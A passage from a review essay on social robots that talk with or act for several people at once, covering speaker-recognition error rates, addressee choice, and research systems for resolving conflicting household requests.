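This way of counting can't show whether ARI handled a patient and a companion well. When a patient asks the companion something, the right response from the robot is silence, but the coding scheme counts silence as a typical sign that ARI has failed to understand. The questionnaires covered things such as ease of use and enjoyment, and had no question about the other person in the room. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues state plainly that their study did not evaluate conversations within groups. The missing figures include how often ARI interrupted a pair, how often it answered the wrong person, and what it did when a patient and a companion wanted different things. (A study in 2025 did test a robot with 27 pairs of people.)

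### Receptionists and whom they serve

A reception desk also gets several visitors at once, though their requests usually compete only for the robot's time. *Come Closer* (2023), a study of how a robot's personality affects how near people stand, describes Charlie, a Furhat robot in the reception area of the National Robotarium, a research centre on Heriot-Watt's Edinburgh campus. Charlie was connected to the visitor management system and could print badges, give directions and help visitors register.

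*FurChat* (Cherakara, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the receptionist that ran on GPT-3.5. Software first sorted a visitor's sentence into a category, such as a question about the building. It then looked up text the team had copied from the Robotarium's website and sent it to the model with a description of the robot's personality and the recent conversation. The model returned an answer and an emoticon, which the robot turned into a facial expression. In the sample conversation, the robot describes the centre's healthcare research, tells a joke and recommends the film *I, Robot*.

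FurChat stayed idle until someone came near, then greeted that person. Cherakara and colleagues say that it talked with visitors one to one, and they leave conversations with several people for later. They present FurChat as a continuation of the laboratory's earlier receptionist, which had policies for acknowledging a newcomer. FurChat was a step back in this respect, because its description contains no rule for a second visitor who arrives during a conversation. The evidence for FurChat is a demonstration and one sample dialogue, with no user study.

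*PARAssist* (2026) describes a mobile robot that takes requests only from a university receptionist. It listens to the receptionist's conversations with students and teachers, compares each voice with a stored sample of the receptionist's, and looks for a task when the receptionist says "hey robot" and makes a request. If a student asks whether a meeting room is free and the receptionist says "hey robot, can you check?", the robot can use the student's question to work out what to check, ask the receptionist whether it has understood, and go. If two students want the same room, the receptionist has to settle it. Having a single principal avoids many of the difficulties of serving several people, but the system relies on the voice match, and students cannot ask the robot for anything directly.

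*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems shown at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In one, an android called ERICA talked with two seated visitors. It gave each of them about a minute as the main speaker and then led a discussion between them. Because the visitors stayed in their seats, the software could point a separate audio channel at each chair and keep a separate history of what each person had said. The language model, GPT-4.1, used these histories to write ERICA's questions. After a mother thanked her daughter for bringing her, ERICA asked the daughter what she thought of her mother's words. The fixed seating mostly solves speaker attribution, and taking turns settles whom to serve as long as both visitors stay seated.

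In the other Osaka exhibit, visitors chatted with two small robots, one of them controlled by a person elsewhere. When that operator pressed a button marked "Back me up", the second robot supported the operator's view. For example, when a visitor objected that dogs are a lot of work, the second robot agreed with the operator that dogs are cute and added that walking them is good exercise. The stakes were low, but the visitor was now arguing with two robots that were both backing one person's view.

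### Nadine, which remembers many people and talks to one

Kang, Ben Moussa and Magnenat-Thalmann (*NADINE*, 2024) connected GPT-4 to Nadine, a humanoid robot at the University of Geneva, and gave it a long-term memory. The software detects the user's face through a camera, compares it with stored faces, and assigns a new identity if it finds no match. It saves each person's conversations in a separate store, in blocks of five exchanges that overlap by one so that context carries over from one block to the next. When that person returns and asks something, the software retrieves the five most relevant passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt.

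Nadine can therefore remember Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday and keep their conversations apart. But Kang and colleagues say they designed the system for one user at a time, and they list detecting who is speaking and talking with groups as future work. If Ana and Ben came together, a system without speaker detection might store Ben's remark as Ana's. The error would last longer than it did with ARI, which the team reset after each session, and Nadine might still attribute Ben's words to Ana weeks later.

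The evaluation consists of examples that compare answers with and without a component, such as the memory or the simulated emotions. They show that the software can recall an earlier conversation, but not how often it does so correctly, and none of them involves two people in front of the robot.

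## 2025: Pairs of people talking to one robot

Abbo and colleagues tested their Furhat system on 30 young adults in 15 pairs. They first reported the results in January 2025 in the preprint *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, and published a revised version in a journal in April 2026. The measurements are the same in both versions, but the team interprets some of them differently in the second.

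The two people in each pair already knew each other, because the team wanted them to talk freely. Participants were 22.7 years old on average, and 22 of the 30 had never interacted with a social robot. They sat facing Furhat and spoke English. Each pair went through two scenarios in varying order, and each scenario lasted 12.4 minutes on average.

In one scenario, the two participants and the robot had a single discussion. In the other, each participant had a separate conversation with the robot on their own topic, such as holidays or films, and they swapped every two or three turns. The preprint compares the second scenario to a hospital reception. The team did not give the robot the role of moderator or assistant in either scenario, and nobody asked it to do anything except talk.

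One member of the team used video of the sessions to mark who had actually spoken and whether each of the robot's replies went to the right person, and a second member checked the marks. They agreed closely on whom the robot should have addressed (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### How often the software knew who was speaking

The software tried to name each speaker by voice and by face. The first three columns below give the results as percentages of sentences. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often a name was right when the software produced one.

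| | Right person | Wrong person | No name | Right, when it gave a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, shared discussion | 18.4 | 4.5 | 77.0 | 80 |
| Voice, separate conversations | 26.8 | 0.4 | 72.8 | 99 |
| Face, shared discussion | 80.0 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Face, separate conversations | 94.7 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 96 |

Voice recognition identified the speaker of fewer than one in five sentences during the shared discussion, even though the software had stored voice samples. Abbo and colleagues attribute this to short interjections, people talking at once and quick changes of speaker. An interjection such as "yeah" gives the software very little sound to compare with a stored sample.

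In most of its failures, however, voice recognition gave no name at all. When it did produce a name, it was right about as often as face recognition in the shared discussion and slightly more often in the separate conversations. Face recognition made up for the missing names because it almost always produced one. It does not depend on how long a person speaks.

This worked well with two people sitting still in front of a camera. It would probably work less well in a kitchen, where Ben may call out from the hall or talk with his head in the fridge. The robot would then depend on the voice match, which in Ghent failed to name the speaker of about three sentences in four.

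The figures also give reason to doubt the rule that the robot should trust the face whenever face and voice disagree. Faces were more reliable over all sentences, but the two can only disagree when voice recognition has produced a name, and in the separate conversations those names were right 99% of the time. This doesn't prove the rule wrong, because the voice software probably identified the long, clear sentences, which the face software may have handled well too. The published figures don't show which was right when they disagreed. Abbo and colleagues now suggest weighting each source by how confident the software is, and expect vision to override voice most often when people talk over each other.

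### A correct answer to the wrong person

Suppose Ana and Ben are having separate conversations with the robot. It has suggested three walks to Ana and three films to Ben. Ana asks, "Which is the shortest?", but the software mistakenly attributes the question to Ben. The language model therefore uses Ben's conversation, picks the shortest film and addresses the reply to him.

The system made no further mistakes after it got the name wrong. The transcription was accurate, the model interpreted the question correctly, and the film is the shortest. But Ana still doesn't know which walk to take, because the robot answered Ben, who hadn't asked.

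If Ana had asked "Which walk is the shortest?", the model could have overridden the label because walks were her topic. But people often leave out words like "walk" because everyone in the room can see who is talking.

With requests that conflict, a single wrong name can hide the conflict altogether. Take "clear the table" from Ana and "leave my papers" from Ben, and assume that the face software mislabels each sentence with the probability measured in the shared discussion, 19.5%, independently of the other. The possible outcomes are then:

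- Both names are right, with a probability of about 64%.
- One name is wrong, so both sentences appear under the same person, with a probability of about 31%.
- Both names are wrong, so the requests are swapped, with a probability of about 4%.

Sentences without a name make up the remainder. The merged case, with both sentences under one name, is about eight times as likely as the swap. If both appear under Ana, they read like one person's request, as they do without labels, and the robot might look for Ana's papers and put Ben's away with the cups. If both appear under Ben, his papers are safe, but the record no longer shows that Ana wants the table bare. At the 4.2% error rate of the separate conversations, the chance of a merged record falls to about 8%.

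The assumption of independence is crude, because errors probably cluster when people talk at once, as two people who disagree are likely to do. The numbers also come from friendly chat, so they are a rough guide to an argument about a table. Even so, a name error in one sentence out of five, which can be tolerable in a conversation about cycling, is a lot for a robot that acts on requests.

### Whom the robot answered

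After each turn, the language model had to name the person its reply was for. The team marked each choice, and the results follow as percentages of the robot's replies.

| | Correct | Incorrect | No addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared discussion | 79.3 | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| Separate conversations | 92.6 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

The shared discussion had more wrong replies, as one would expect from its worse speaker recognition. But the wrong names don't account for all the misdirected replies. According to the preprint, most occurred when the model tried to involve both participants in one response.

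In one example, participant A said that they liked fast roller coasters. The robot agreed and then asked participant B, by name, whether B liked them too. The words were fine, but the model had to choose one addressee for the whole reply and chose A, so the robot kept looking at A while it questioned B. The preprint counts this as an incorrect attempt, while the journal version presents it as inclusive behaviour that is sometimes ambiguous. Participants often liked such turns when the robot's gaze moved with the words. Part of the error rate therefore comes from allowing only one addressee per reply, and the preprint proposes letting the model address each person in a separate sentence.

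In another excerpt, A had taken up cycling, and the robot asked whether A rode alone or in a group. B talked over the robot and asked, "Have you tried mountain biking?" The robot replied that mountain biking adds a challenge and asked which trails A usually rode. Abbo and colleagues read this as the system staying with A and neglecting B, a trade-off between keeping a conversation stable and responding to newcomers.

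That reading is possible, but the robot's reply was about B's subject, so B's words had reached the model. The software may have labeled them with A's name, in which case the model would have attributed the mention of mountain biking to A. B may also have been asking A, in which case the robot should have said nothing. The transcript is consistent with all of these explanations, but each would need a different fix.

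The team also marked a few choices as "interesting", 3.8% in the shared discussion and 1.7% in the separate conversations. In these replies, the model brought in someone other than the latest speaker, which improved the conversation. Participants appreciated them because they made the conversation more inclusive. A quiet person, for instance, gets a chance to speak that the more talkative one would not have given them.

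(The preprint adds these to the correct replies and reports that 94.3% of choices in the separate conversations were appropriate. The three columns already add up to 100% without them, so this sum is only valid if the interesting choices came out of the incorrect ones, whereas the preprint's own table lists them under the correct ones. The journal version leaves the 94.3% out.)

The preprint illustrates an "interesting" choice with an exchange about travel. A mentions a trip to Peru, and when B later asks the robot for a destination, it suggests Peru. The example doesn't fit the definition very well, since B was the latest speaker. The journal version uses the same exchange as an example of the robot reusing one person's information in its answer to the other. The reuse was harmless between friends who had both heard about the trip.

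### Answering the last speaker and siding with them

Abbo and colleagues report that the model usually addressed whoever had spoken most recently. People normally do the same when they answer a question, and the team marked replies on the basis that an answer should ideally go to the person who asked.

It doesn't follow that the robot takes the last speaker's side. Suppose Ana says "clear the table" and Ben then says "leave my papers". The robot could turn to Ben and answer in several ways:

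- "Of course, I'll leave them where they are."
- "Ana needs the whole table. Could I put them on the shelf?"
- "Ana asked first, so I'm going to move them."

All three replies address Ben, and by the Ghent standard all three would count as correct. The first does what Ben wants, the second looks for a compromise, and the third favours Ana. The study measured only whom the robot looks at, which is a separate choice from whose request it carries out. To find a last-speaker effect, a tendency to favour a request because it was spoken last, researchers would have to give the robot something to decide.

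The habit could still make such an effect more likely, though this is conjecture. Agreeing is the easiest reply to a request, so a model that always answers the latest speaker will often agree to that person's request and leave the earlier speaker without an answer. Ana might reasonably take the silence as a refusal.

### The delay before an answer

The robot took 1.35 seconds on average to begin its reply, and 4.88 seconds at most. These times were measured from when the transcript was ready, so the pause that participants noticed also included the time Microsoft's service took to finish it.

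GPT-3.5 accounted for 0.76 seconds of the average delay. Even with an instant model, about 0.6 seconds of other processing would have remained, plus the time for transcription. The robot already started speaking as soon as the model had written one complete sentence. The team plans to have the model start on a reply before the person has finished talking, then drop or extend that reply when the robot's turn comes.

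A delay causes more trouble with two people than with one. If Ana is alone and asks the robot a question, she waits. If Ben is there too, he may say something else during the pause, and the robot's answer to Ana then sounds like an answer to him. He is especially likely to think a reply such as "Yes, good idea" is meant for him. Participants complained that the delays broke the rhythm of the conversation. The team found that in the shared discussion, people often changed the subject or started talking again before the robot replied.

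### What the participants thought of it

The participants liked the shared discussion slightly better, although the robot made more mistakes in it. On average, they rated their engagement at 3.71 out of 5 in the shared discussion and 3.60 in the separate conversations, and how natural the conversation felt at 3.07 and 2.90. They rated the separate conversations higher for the timing of turns (3.93 against 3.60) and the accuracy of the robot's information (4.23 against 3.80).

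The answers to the yes-or-no questions are easier to judge as numbers of people. Each percentage is a share of 30 participants.

| Question | Shared discussion | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot was socially present | 20 | 15 |
| Robot interrupted or spoke over someone | 18 | 17 |
| Robot consistently identified the right speaker | 22 | 20 |

These differences are small, and the team calls its analysis exploratory. The journal version also describes the second row as the share of turns with interruptions, 60.0% against 56.7%, but the table it cites reports participants' answers. The gap is therefore one person, and the study doesn't give a count of how often the robot interrupted.

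The last row shows that slightly fewer participants thought the robot had consistently identified the speaker in the separate conversations, even though it chose the right addressee much more often there. The difference is only two people, but the questionnaire clearly did not reflect the 13-point improvement in measured accuracy. A likely reason is that a shared topic hides errors. If the robot answers Ana instead of Ben about roller coasters, the remark still makes sense to both. In separate conversations, a remark about films in the middle of Ana's holiday plans is obviously misplaced.

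Twenty-six participants found that the robot effectively told the speaker and the partner apart in the individual conversations. Ten reported that it had mistakenly involved the other person or misdirected a response, so at least six people must have reported both, and they seem to have forgiven occasional mistakes. One participant complained that Furhat "clearly looked at me but responded to my partner", and others had to repeat themselves.

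Five participants remarked that the robot did not use what they had told it earlier. The system stored such information, but the model didn't reliably include it in its replies. A robot that tracks people's goals could therefore fail even when it has recorded them correctly. Ben's wish about his papers could be in the history, under the right name, and still have no influence on the reply.

These results all come from one laboratory and involve pairs of young friends and an old model. Abbo and colleagues note that a newer model or a different recognition service could give substantially different results. A newer model would probably write better replies and might correct more wrong labels from context, but it would not improve the voice matching, which happens before the model receives anything.

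### Comparing it with a robot built for one person

The Ghent study did not compare its robot with another system, because the team found no accepted baseline for open conversation among several people. The study can therefore show how often the robot erred, but not how much the added components helped.

Another experiment published in 2025 made that comparison with 27 pairs. The researchers connected a language model to a social robot's perception and movement, and built a baseline that could handle only one person. Each pair interacted four times with each system, in a mix of set tasks and open conversation, for a total of 108 interactions per system. Because every pair used both, differences in temperament between pairs could not produce a difference between the systems.

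Participants slightly preferred the multi-party system, and interaction with it was more balanced overall. The researchers call the results exploratory. One might expect a stronger preference, since the baseline had no way of dealing with two people.

One explanation is that a language model works fairly well without being told who is talking, as long as the conversation stays on one topic. Participants may also have cared more about the quality of the answers than about whom the robot addressed, or the multi-party system may have made mistakes, as the Ghent robot did, and lost some of its advantage as a result. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two systems differed in many parts.

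The robot's makers at Heriot-Watt had argued for this kind of mixed testing in *A Holistic Evaluation Methodology for Multi-Party Spoken Conversational Agents* (2024), which points out that the field had no standard evaluation covering both how well such systems did their task and what people thought of them. The paper proposes combining questionnaires with experiments in which people have tasks to complete, so that researchers can measure how accurately the system tracks each person's goal. The Ghent figures support the argument, because the scenario in which the robot addressed the wrong person about twice as often did better on the questionnaires.

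The user study in *ARIS* (2026) also used pairs, but it was a much easier test because the two participants in each session talked to the robot one after the other. In one round, the robot used only speech recognition and the language model Grok 2. In the other, it could also recognise a returning face and used a "Social World Model", a component for understanding how people are related. The order of the two systems varied from pair to pair. This design can show whether people value a robot that knows who they are and whom they know. But nobody talks over anyone else, and the robot never has to choose whom to answer, so the errors that dominated in Ghent can't occur.

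### Saying "you" to a group in German

In *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025) tested at a museum in Bonn whether visitors were more satisfied when a robot spoke to them as a group.

English makes this easy to overlook because "you" can mean one person or several. To ask "How can I help you?", a German speaker has to choose between "dir" for one person and "euch" for several, so a robot that says "dir" to a couple grammatically addresses only one of them. Designers who copy English conversation patterns into German can make this mistake without noticing.

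The team used a Furhat robot for just over three weeks in the summer of 2024 and a virtual character on a screen for two and a half weeks that autumn. Visitors pressed a buzzer to give their consent and start a conversation. A camera counted the people in front of the robot, and the software averaged the count over several frames so that a brief miscount would not change the grammar. Answers came from a prepared collection about the exhibitions and robotics, and the language model Llama 3 responded to anything the collection didn't cover.

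Groups heard the plural on days when the group version was switched on, and the singular on other days. People who came alone always heard the singular. Afterwards, visitors rated 11 statements about the conversation on a five-point scale. The final sample was 188 people, 113 who talked to Furhat and 75 who talked to the virtual character. Most groups were pairs, and the largest had five members.

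The plural made no significant difference:

| | Average satisfaction (out of 5) | Test across the three situations |
|---|---|---|
| Furhat | 3.46 | p = 0.15 |
| Virtual character | 3.27 | p = 0.76 |

The three situations were a person alone, a group addressed in the singular and a group addressed in the plural. With Furhat, the group version did worst, if anything. Its largest difference was with people who came alone, and this too could easily be chance (p = 0.13). (The description of the results and the caption of the accompanying chart disagree about the order of the three, so even the direction is uncertain.)

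Müller and colleagues calculate that their 188 participants gave them a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and that they would have needed 270 for the usual 80%. But they analysed the robot and the virtual character separately, and with only the 113 people who met Furhat, the chance on the same assumptions is about 40%. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that the plural doesn't help, and the study doesn't support the idea that it does.

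A real effect could also have failed to show for several reasons. Many answers contain no "you" at all, such as a reply about the weather. Some conversations began with one person, and others joined later. Visitors may not have noticed the grammar, and the team didn't ask them whether they had felt addressed as a group. Müller and colleagues suspect that people may expect a machine to talk to one person at a time, and that words are too weak a signal unless the robot's gaze and timing also change. The Ghent participants' complaints seem to fit this explanation, since they were about moments when the robot's words and gaze pointed to different people.

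Using the plural can also cause problems when people disagree. "Was möchtet ihr?" ("What would you all like?") invites one answer for the whole group. That suits a family asking the way to an exhibit, but if Ana wants the table cleared and Ben doesn't, it encourages whoever speaks first to answer for both. The robot can use its camera to count two people, but not to tell whether they want the same thing.

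### Nobody asked the robots to choose

In the Ghent study, if two people wanted to talk about different things, the robot could satisfy both by taking turns. In the museum, visitors asked for information, and giving it to one person took nothing away from another. The 27-pair comparison had set tasks, but its main findings, a slight preference and a better balance, do not measure how the robot handled two people's requests when it could not meet both.

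An earlier system dealt with something closer to a disagreement. *Detecting Agreement in Multi-party Conversational AI* (2023), from Heriot-Watt, describes a two-player quiz in which the software detects whether the players agree on a final answer and responds accordingly. Players who disagree still both want the right answer, and one of them may be wrong. Ana and Ben want different things from the same table, so no fact would settle their disagreement.

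None of these robots had to do physical tasks for people, either, and a misdirected reply wastes only a few seconds. The Ghent participants' tolerance of mistakes is therefore poor evidence of how a family would feel about a robot that had arms and made mistakes as often.

The Ghent method would nonetheless be useful for testing contradictory requests, because it records each step separately. If a robot moves Ben's papers, the software may have attached the wrong name to his sentence, or the model may have ignored his correctly labelled request, or weighed both requests and chosen Ana's. People watching the robot could not tell these causes apart. A researcher could check the logs for the name the software attached and the input the model received, then correct the name, run the same conversation again, and see whether the robot still moves the papers.

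## 2025: Household robots given contradictory instructions

In 2025, two research groups wrote software that looks for conflicts between people and the robot's task before the robot acts. Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) introduce theirs, *MAP*, with a hypothetical example. One person has told a household robot to leave the kitchen counter alone because the sealant along its edge is fresh. Another person, who doesn't know this, asks the robot to put the groceries there. MAP is a planning program that people use through a web page, and Lee and colleagues tried it without a robot.

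### MAP and the kitchen counter

MAP divides the work among three agents, each a language model (here GPT-4) with its own instructions and tools for one part of the task. The work has three stages, reflection, analysis and feedback, which Lee and colleagues adapted from a method for resolving conflicts between people. For example, suppose that Ana has resealed the counter and Ben comes home with the shopping.

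Both have to write down their preferences, schedules and rules before MAP can help them. Ana's document might include "nothing on the counter until Friday, the sealant is wet". Software cuts the documents into short passages and stores them in a database that it can search by wording and by meaning.

Reflection means collecting everything relevant to a request. When Ben asks the robot to put the groceries on the counter, an agent called the Planner receives his request and has the Rule Manager do the searching. The Rule Manager breaks the job into small questions such as "What are Ana's rules for the kitchen?" The Rule Retriever finds the passages most relevant to each question and answers from them. If it finds no answer, the Rule Manager rewords the question and tries a few more times. The Rule Manager then gives the Planner a record with a separate entry for each person, so Ana's rule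 stays under her name.

In the analysis stage, the Planner compares Ben's request with Ana's rule and writes a plan that deals with the conflict. The plan might be to put the bags on the table and explain that the sealant is wet until Friday. Ben can ask which rules the plan relies on, and the Planner summarises them.

Ben can object by giving feedback, for example that the table is full or that the sealant has dried early. The Planner keeps his remark in the conversation and plans again. This version of MAP did not write such changes back into the documents, so Ana's line would still read "Friday". Lee and colleagues also describe no check on who may change whose rule, so if Ben says that Ana has lifted the ban, the Planner has only his statement as evidence.

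The counter is an easy case, because the two people differ mainly in what they know. Ben doesn't want his bread stuck to wet sealant, and he will probably withdraw the request once he hears about it. An explanation wouldn't settle the argument over the table. For conflicts like that, MAP needs a rule. Lee and colleagues wrote three scenarios, each with three invented users and its own way of settling disputes:

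| Scenario | What people's wishes collide over | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting rooms in a consulting firm | The same room at the same time | Client consultations first, then team meetings, brainstorming and everything else |
| Robot in a care home | Overlapping schedules and preferences | Alphabetical order of first names |
| Thermostat in a shared house | The temperature of shared rooms | The housemates talk it over |

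These rules serve the same purpose as the weights in Yang and colleagues' formula, and people supply both. The alphabetical rule is easy to check, but it would put a resident called Zoe last every day. Serving residents in order also doesn't help if they want opposite things.

The thermostat shows what happens without a rule. The published excerpt from the Planner's prompt tells the model that the housemates regard 70 degrees as normal and that no answer may conflict with anybody's preferences. If one housemate wants at most 70 and another wants 80, no setting satisfies that instruction, and the excerpt doesn't tell the model whose preference to break. (Lee and colleagues give these temperatures in Celsius in one place, which would make it a very hot house.)

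### How well MAP worked

To test the division of labour, Lee and colleagues compared MAP with a single GPT-4 chat agent. Each scenario had 60 rules and 12 conflicts. Each system wrote plans for the five weekdays three times per scenario, for a total of 45 plans per system. The researcher who designed the scenarios also wrote the correct solutions.

The single agent considered only about half the rules, and in its worst scenario it handled about 30% of the conflicts correctly. For example, it missed that several people had asked for the same room at noon on Friday. MAP did significantly better in all three scenarios. Much of the improvement probably comes from a more thorough search, because a model that hasn't found Ana's rule can't detect that Ben's request breaks it. GPT-4 is an old model, and 60 short rules are very little text for a current one, so the comparison is weak evidence that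 today's models would need three agents for the same job.

Twelve people then used MAP through its web page for about an hour each, making weekly plans in two of the three scenarios, and discussed it in interviews. Ten thought finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, because keeping track of everyone's preferences is tiring and arguments are unpleasant. Eleven found the program saved them effort. Eight stressed the value of seeing the program's reasoning and being able to correct it.

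Seven participants noticed that MAP missed relevant rules, misjudged what counted as a conflict, or resolved similar conflicts differently. One complained, "Sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's," and said that at other times it did the reverse. This participant couldn't plan around such switching, even if it might be roughly fair over many weeks. Others wanted to see which rules MAP had used and which it had missed, and one suggested that it flag preferences it was unsure about. Lee and colleagues propose adding an agent to check the Planner's work or using formal verification, which proves by a fixed procedure that a plan obeys the stated rules.

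The study provides little evidence about how people react when the program favors someone else's request over theirs, because the users in its scenarios were invented and no participant had a request overridden. Participants' relief was mostly about not having to keep track of requests.

### COMMET and the person at the sink

A written rule doesn't help when the robot meets someone it didn't expect. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that has been told to put an apple in the sink and finds someone else washing their hands there. The robot could wait, look for another sink, ask its user for help or tell the person to leave.

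COMMET sorts such problems into four types. In a goal absence conflict, the object the robot needs is missing. In an object state conflict, something has changed, such as a door that is now closed or a container that is now full. In a human occupancy conflict, a person is using the space or object the robot needs, such as the sink. In a human interaction conflict, another person speaks to the robot or gives it an order while it is working. For example, Ben might call out "leave my papers" while the robot is clearing the table for Ana.

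The team collected 1,759 examples in homes and other indoor spaces. A person played the robot and recorded what its camera would see, while other people got in the way. The data also contain everyday conversation unrelated to the robot, so that the robot learns to keep working when it hears such talk.

Detection has two stages, because a large model is slow. COMMET starts by turning the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts or pictures are similar. It compares any speech it has transcribed with stored sentences. If the closest match scores above 0.88, it reports a human interaction conflict at once. In parallel, it compares the task, the current step and the camera image with stored examples:

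$$S = \max_i \left[0.87\cos(p_i, p) + 0.13\cos(o_i, o)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the embedding of the task and step, $o$ is the embedding of the camera image, and $p_i$ and $o_i$ belong to stored example $i$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If $S$ is at least 0.93 or 0.94, COMMET adopts the label of the best match, which may be "normal". Otherwise it passes the case to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts text and images, which the team had trained further on its own examples. The two thresholds are for the larger and smaller versions of that model.

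| Method | All cases (%) | Normal cases (%) | Conflicts (%) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 5.01 |
| Comparison with stored examples only | 75.0 | 90.0 | 55.4 | 0.06 |
| Smaller Qwen model only | 84.0 | 98.3 | 65.2 | 1.55 |
| Larger Qwen model only | 87.3 | 95.0 | 77.2 | 2.01 |
| COMMET with the smaller model | 84.4 | 98.3 | 66.3 | 1.34 |
| COMMET with the larger model | 87.3 | 95.0 | 77.2 | 1.81 |

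COMMET with the larger model is exactly as accurate as that model alone, so nearly all its advantage over GPT-4o comes from training on the team's own examples, which GPT-4o did not receive. The two-stage design makes COMMET about 10% faster than the larger model alone. If every case goes through the quick comparison first, the timings imply that about seven in eight then went on to Qwen.

The accuracy figures are also rather generous. Li and colleagues report 224 test samples, but their percentages fit 212, with 120 normal cases and 92 conflicts. Most samples were frames taken every half second from recordings of two tasks, so many must look alike. The team also appears to have chosen the thresholds by their accuracy on these same samples. Even so, the best version got 21 of the 92 conflicts wrong.

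The team counts people as conflicts only when they are within about a metre, since someone farther away may move before the robot arrives. A check that takes 1.8 seconds may therefore come too late, because a robot travelling at half a metre per second covers 90 centimetres in that time.

### Whose preference COMMET uses

When COMMET finds a conflict, it chooses a response that suits its user. Before the robot starts work, the user looks at 20 scenes, five for each type of conflict, and picks one of four responses to each. If another person interrupts, for example, the robot can ignore the interruption, pause and chat, switch to the new person or task, or inform the user and wait. The user also rates how urgent each situation is on a three-level scale. A high rating means the robot should put finishing the user's task first, while a low rating means it may compromise to keep the peace.

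When a real conflict occurs, the software gives GPT-4o the new scene and the user's five answers for that type of conflict. GPT-4o summarises what the user seems to prefer and picks a response. Li and colleagues built a page where people can rate these choices, but they report no ratings, so their accuracy figures cover only conflict detection. They outline how the system would work on a real robot but leave experiments with one to future work.

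Li and colleagues consider only the preferences of the person whose task the robot is doing, and treat everyone else as a disturbance to that task. If the robot is clearing the table for Ana and Ben objects, GPT-4o bases the robot's response on Ana's five answers. If she usually chose to ignore interruptions, the robot is likely to put Ben's papers away. Ben's wishes matter only as far as Ana wanted the robot to be accommodating, and none of the four responses is to ask him why he objects. If Ben had been the first to give the robot a task, the same software would have favoured him.

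COMMET also receives the words of background speech without the speaker's name. If Ana herself calls out "stop, leave the papers", her words might match a stored interruption, and the software would treat its own user as someone else. Li and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from the rule that any close enough match counts as another person trying to interact.

A robot can reasonably serve whoever gave it the task when the other person is a stranger at a public sink, but in a shared flat the same rule favours whoever asks first.

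### Nine options for a robot in the middle

*Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, a workshop paper by Civit, Stower and colleagues from August 2024, lists what a robot could do when two people want different things from it. They ran no experiment. The right-hand column applies their list to the table.

| Option | With Ana's table and Ben's papers |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or wait until the people agree | The robot leaves everything where it is |
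| Pick a preference at random | It tosses a coin |
| Follow the expert, if there is one | Nobody is an expert on this table |
| Find an intermediate or alternative solution | It clears the cups and stacks the papers at one end |
| Weigh the preferences and follow the most significant | Ben wins if lost tax papers matter more than a tidy table |
| Weigh them and alternate in proportion | Ben gets his way two days in three |
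| Use an optimisation algorithm with several objectives | It searches for the layout that serves both as well as possible |
| Talk to one person to refine their preference | It asks Ana how much space she needs |
| Talk to everyone to reach an agreement | It asks them both what would work |

Weighing, alternating in proportion and optimising all need a weight for each person's wishes. Civit and colleagues name things that might matter, including people's roles, how strongly they feel and what follows from choosing one preference over the other. They don't say how to turn these into a weight. (If the designers leave the weighing to a language model, it may already favour some speakers, which researchers tested in 2026.)

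Asking Ana how much space she needs takes little effort and might remove the conflict. The robot may lose some goodwill by talking to both people, as Shamekhi's meeting robot did when it led people through a disagreement.

Civit and colleagues pair the options with four levels of explanation. The robot can act without explanation, give the reason for its decision, say that another person's preference conflicts with the request, or pass on that person's reason. In the kitchen, Ana might hear nothing, "I'm leaving the papers", "Ben wants them to stay" or "Ben's tax return is due tomorrow". The last is the most useful to her, but the robot can say it only if Ben has told the robot his reason, and he may not have wanted Ana to know.

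Civit and colleagues' main example is a robot that brings someone food and drink at home. The person's nutritionist has told the robot that the person should have less sugar, but the person asks for a soda. If the robot refuses, the person may stop trusting it and fetch the soda anyway. If it brings the soda, it ignores the nutritionist's advice. It could offer water instead, with or without mentioning the nutritionist. The researchers also suggest that the robot tell the nutritionist that the person accepted the water but didn't seem happy, so that the nutritionist can allow a few sodas a week. That might produce a better rule, but the robot would also be reporting to someone else on what the person does at home.

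Their open questions are mostly about people. They ask how different ways of resolving a conflict affect trust and acceptance, and whether people engage more or less with a robot that mediates. They also ask what happens to trust when a robot could do what someone wants but doesn't, and how relations between two people change when the robot keeps following one person's instructions. The studies of MAP and COMMET don't answer any of these questions, because neither put two people with opposing wishes in front of the same robot.

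Civit and colleagues ask how a robot can keep learning people's preferences, detect when those preferences conflict, find a compromise, and determine whether it can carry the compromise out. COMMET addresses conflict detection, and MAP addresses both detection and compromise. A robot that moves papers must also identify whose they are.

### Whose things are whose

Three benchmarks test whether a robot can use the information it has about the people it works for. Each measures a different ability, mainly in simulation.

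| Benchmark | Task | Best software (% success) | For comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersONAL | Go to a particular person's object in an unfamiliar home | 28.9 | 63.5 for people |
| MEMENTO | Move objects as asked, using memories of a person | 85.1 with one memory, 63.9 with two | 95.0 when the instruction says everything |
| UcON | Find an object, given the household's habits | 30.6 | 25.1 without the habits |

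*PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a robot can find an object from a description of who owns what in a home. The robot receives the description and a request such as "Find Lily's backpack", and succeeds if it stops within a metre of the right object. Each person owns one object at the easy level and several at the medium level. At the hard level, people also share objects, so the living-room fireplace might belong to both Brycen and Roman. The best software succeeded in 38.2% of easy episodes and 20.0% of hard ones. In a separate task, locating the object on a map made in advance, the best method scored 25.3% at the easy level and 15.2% at the hard level. A small robot in a real office located the right object in 5 of 15 trials.

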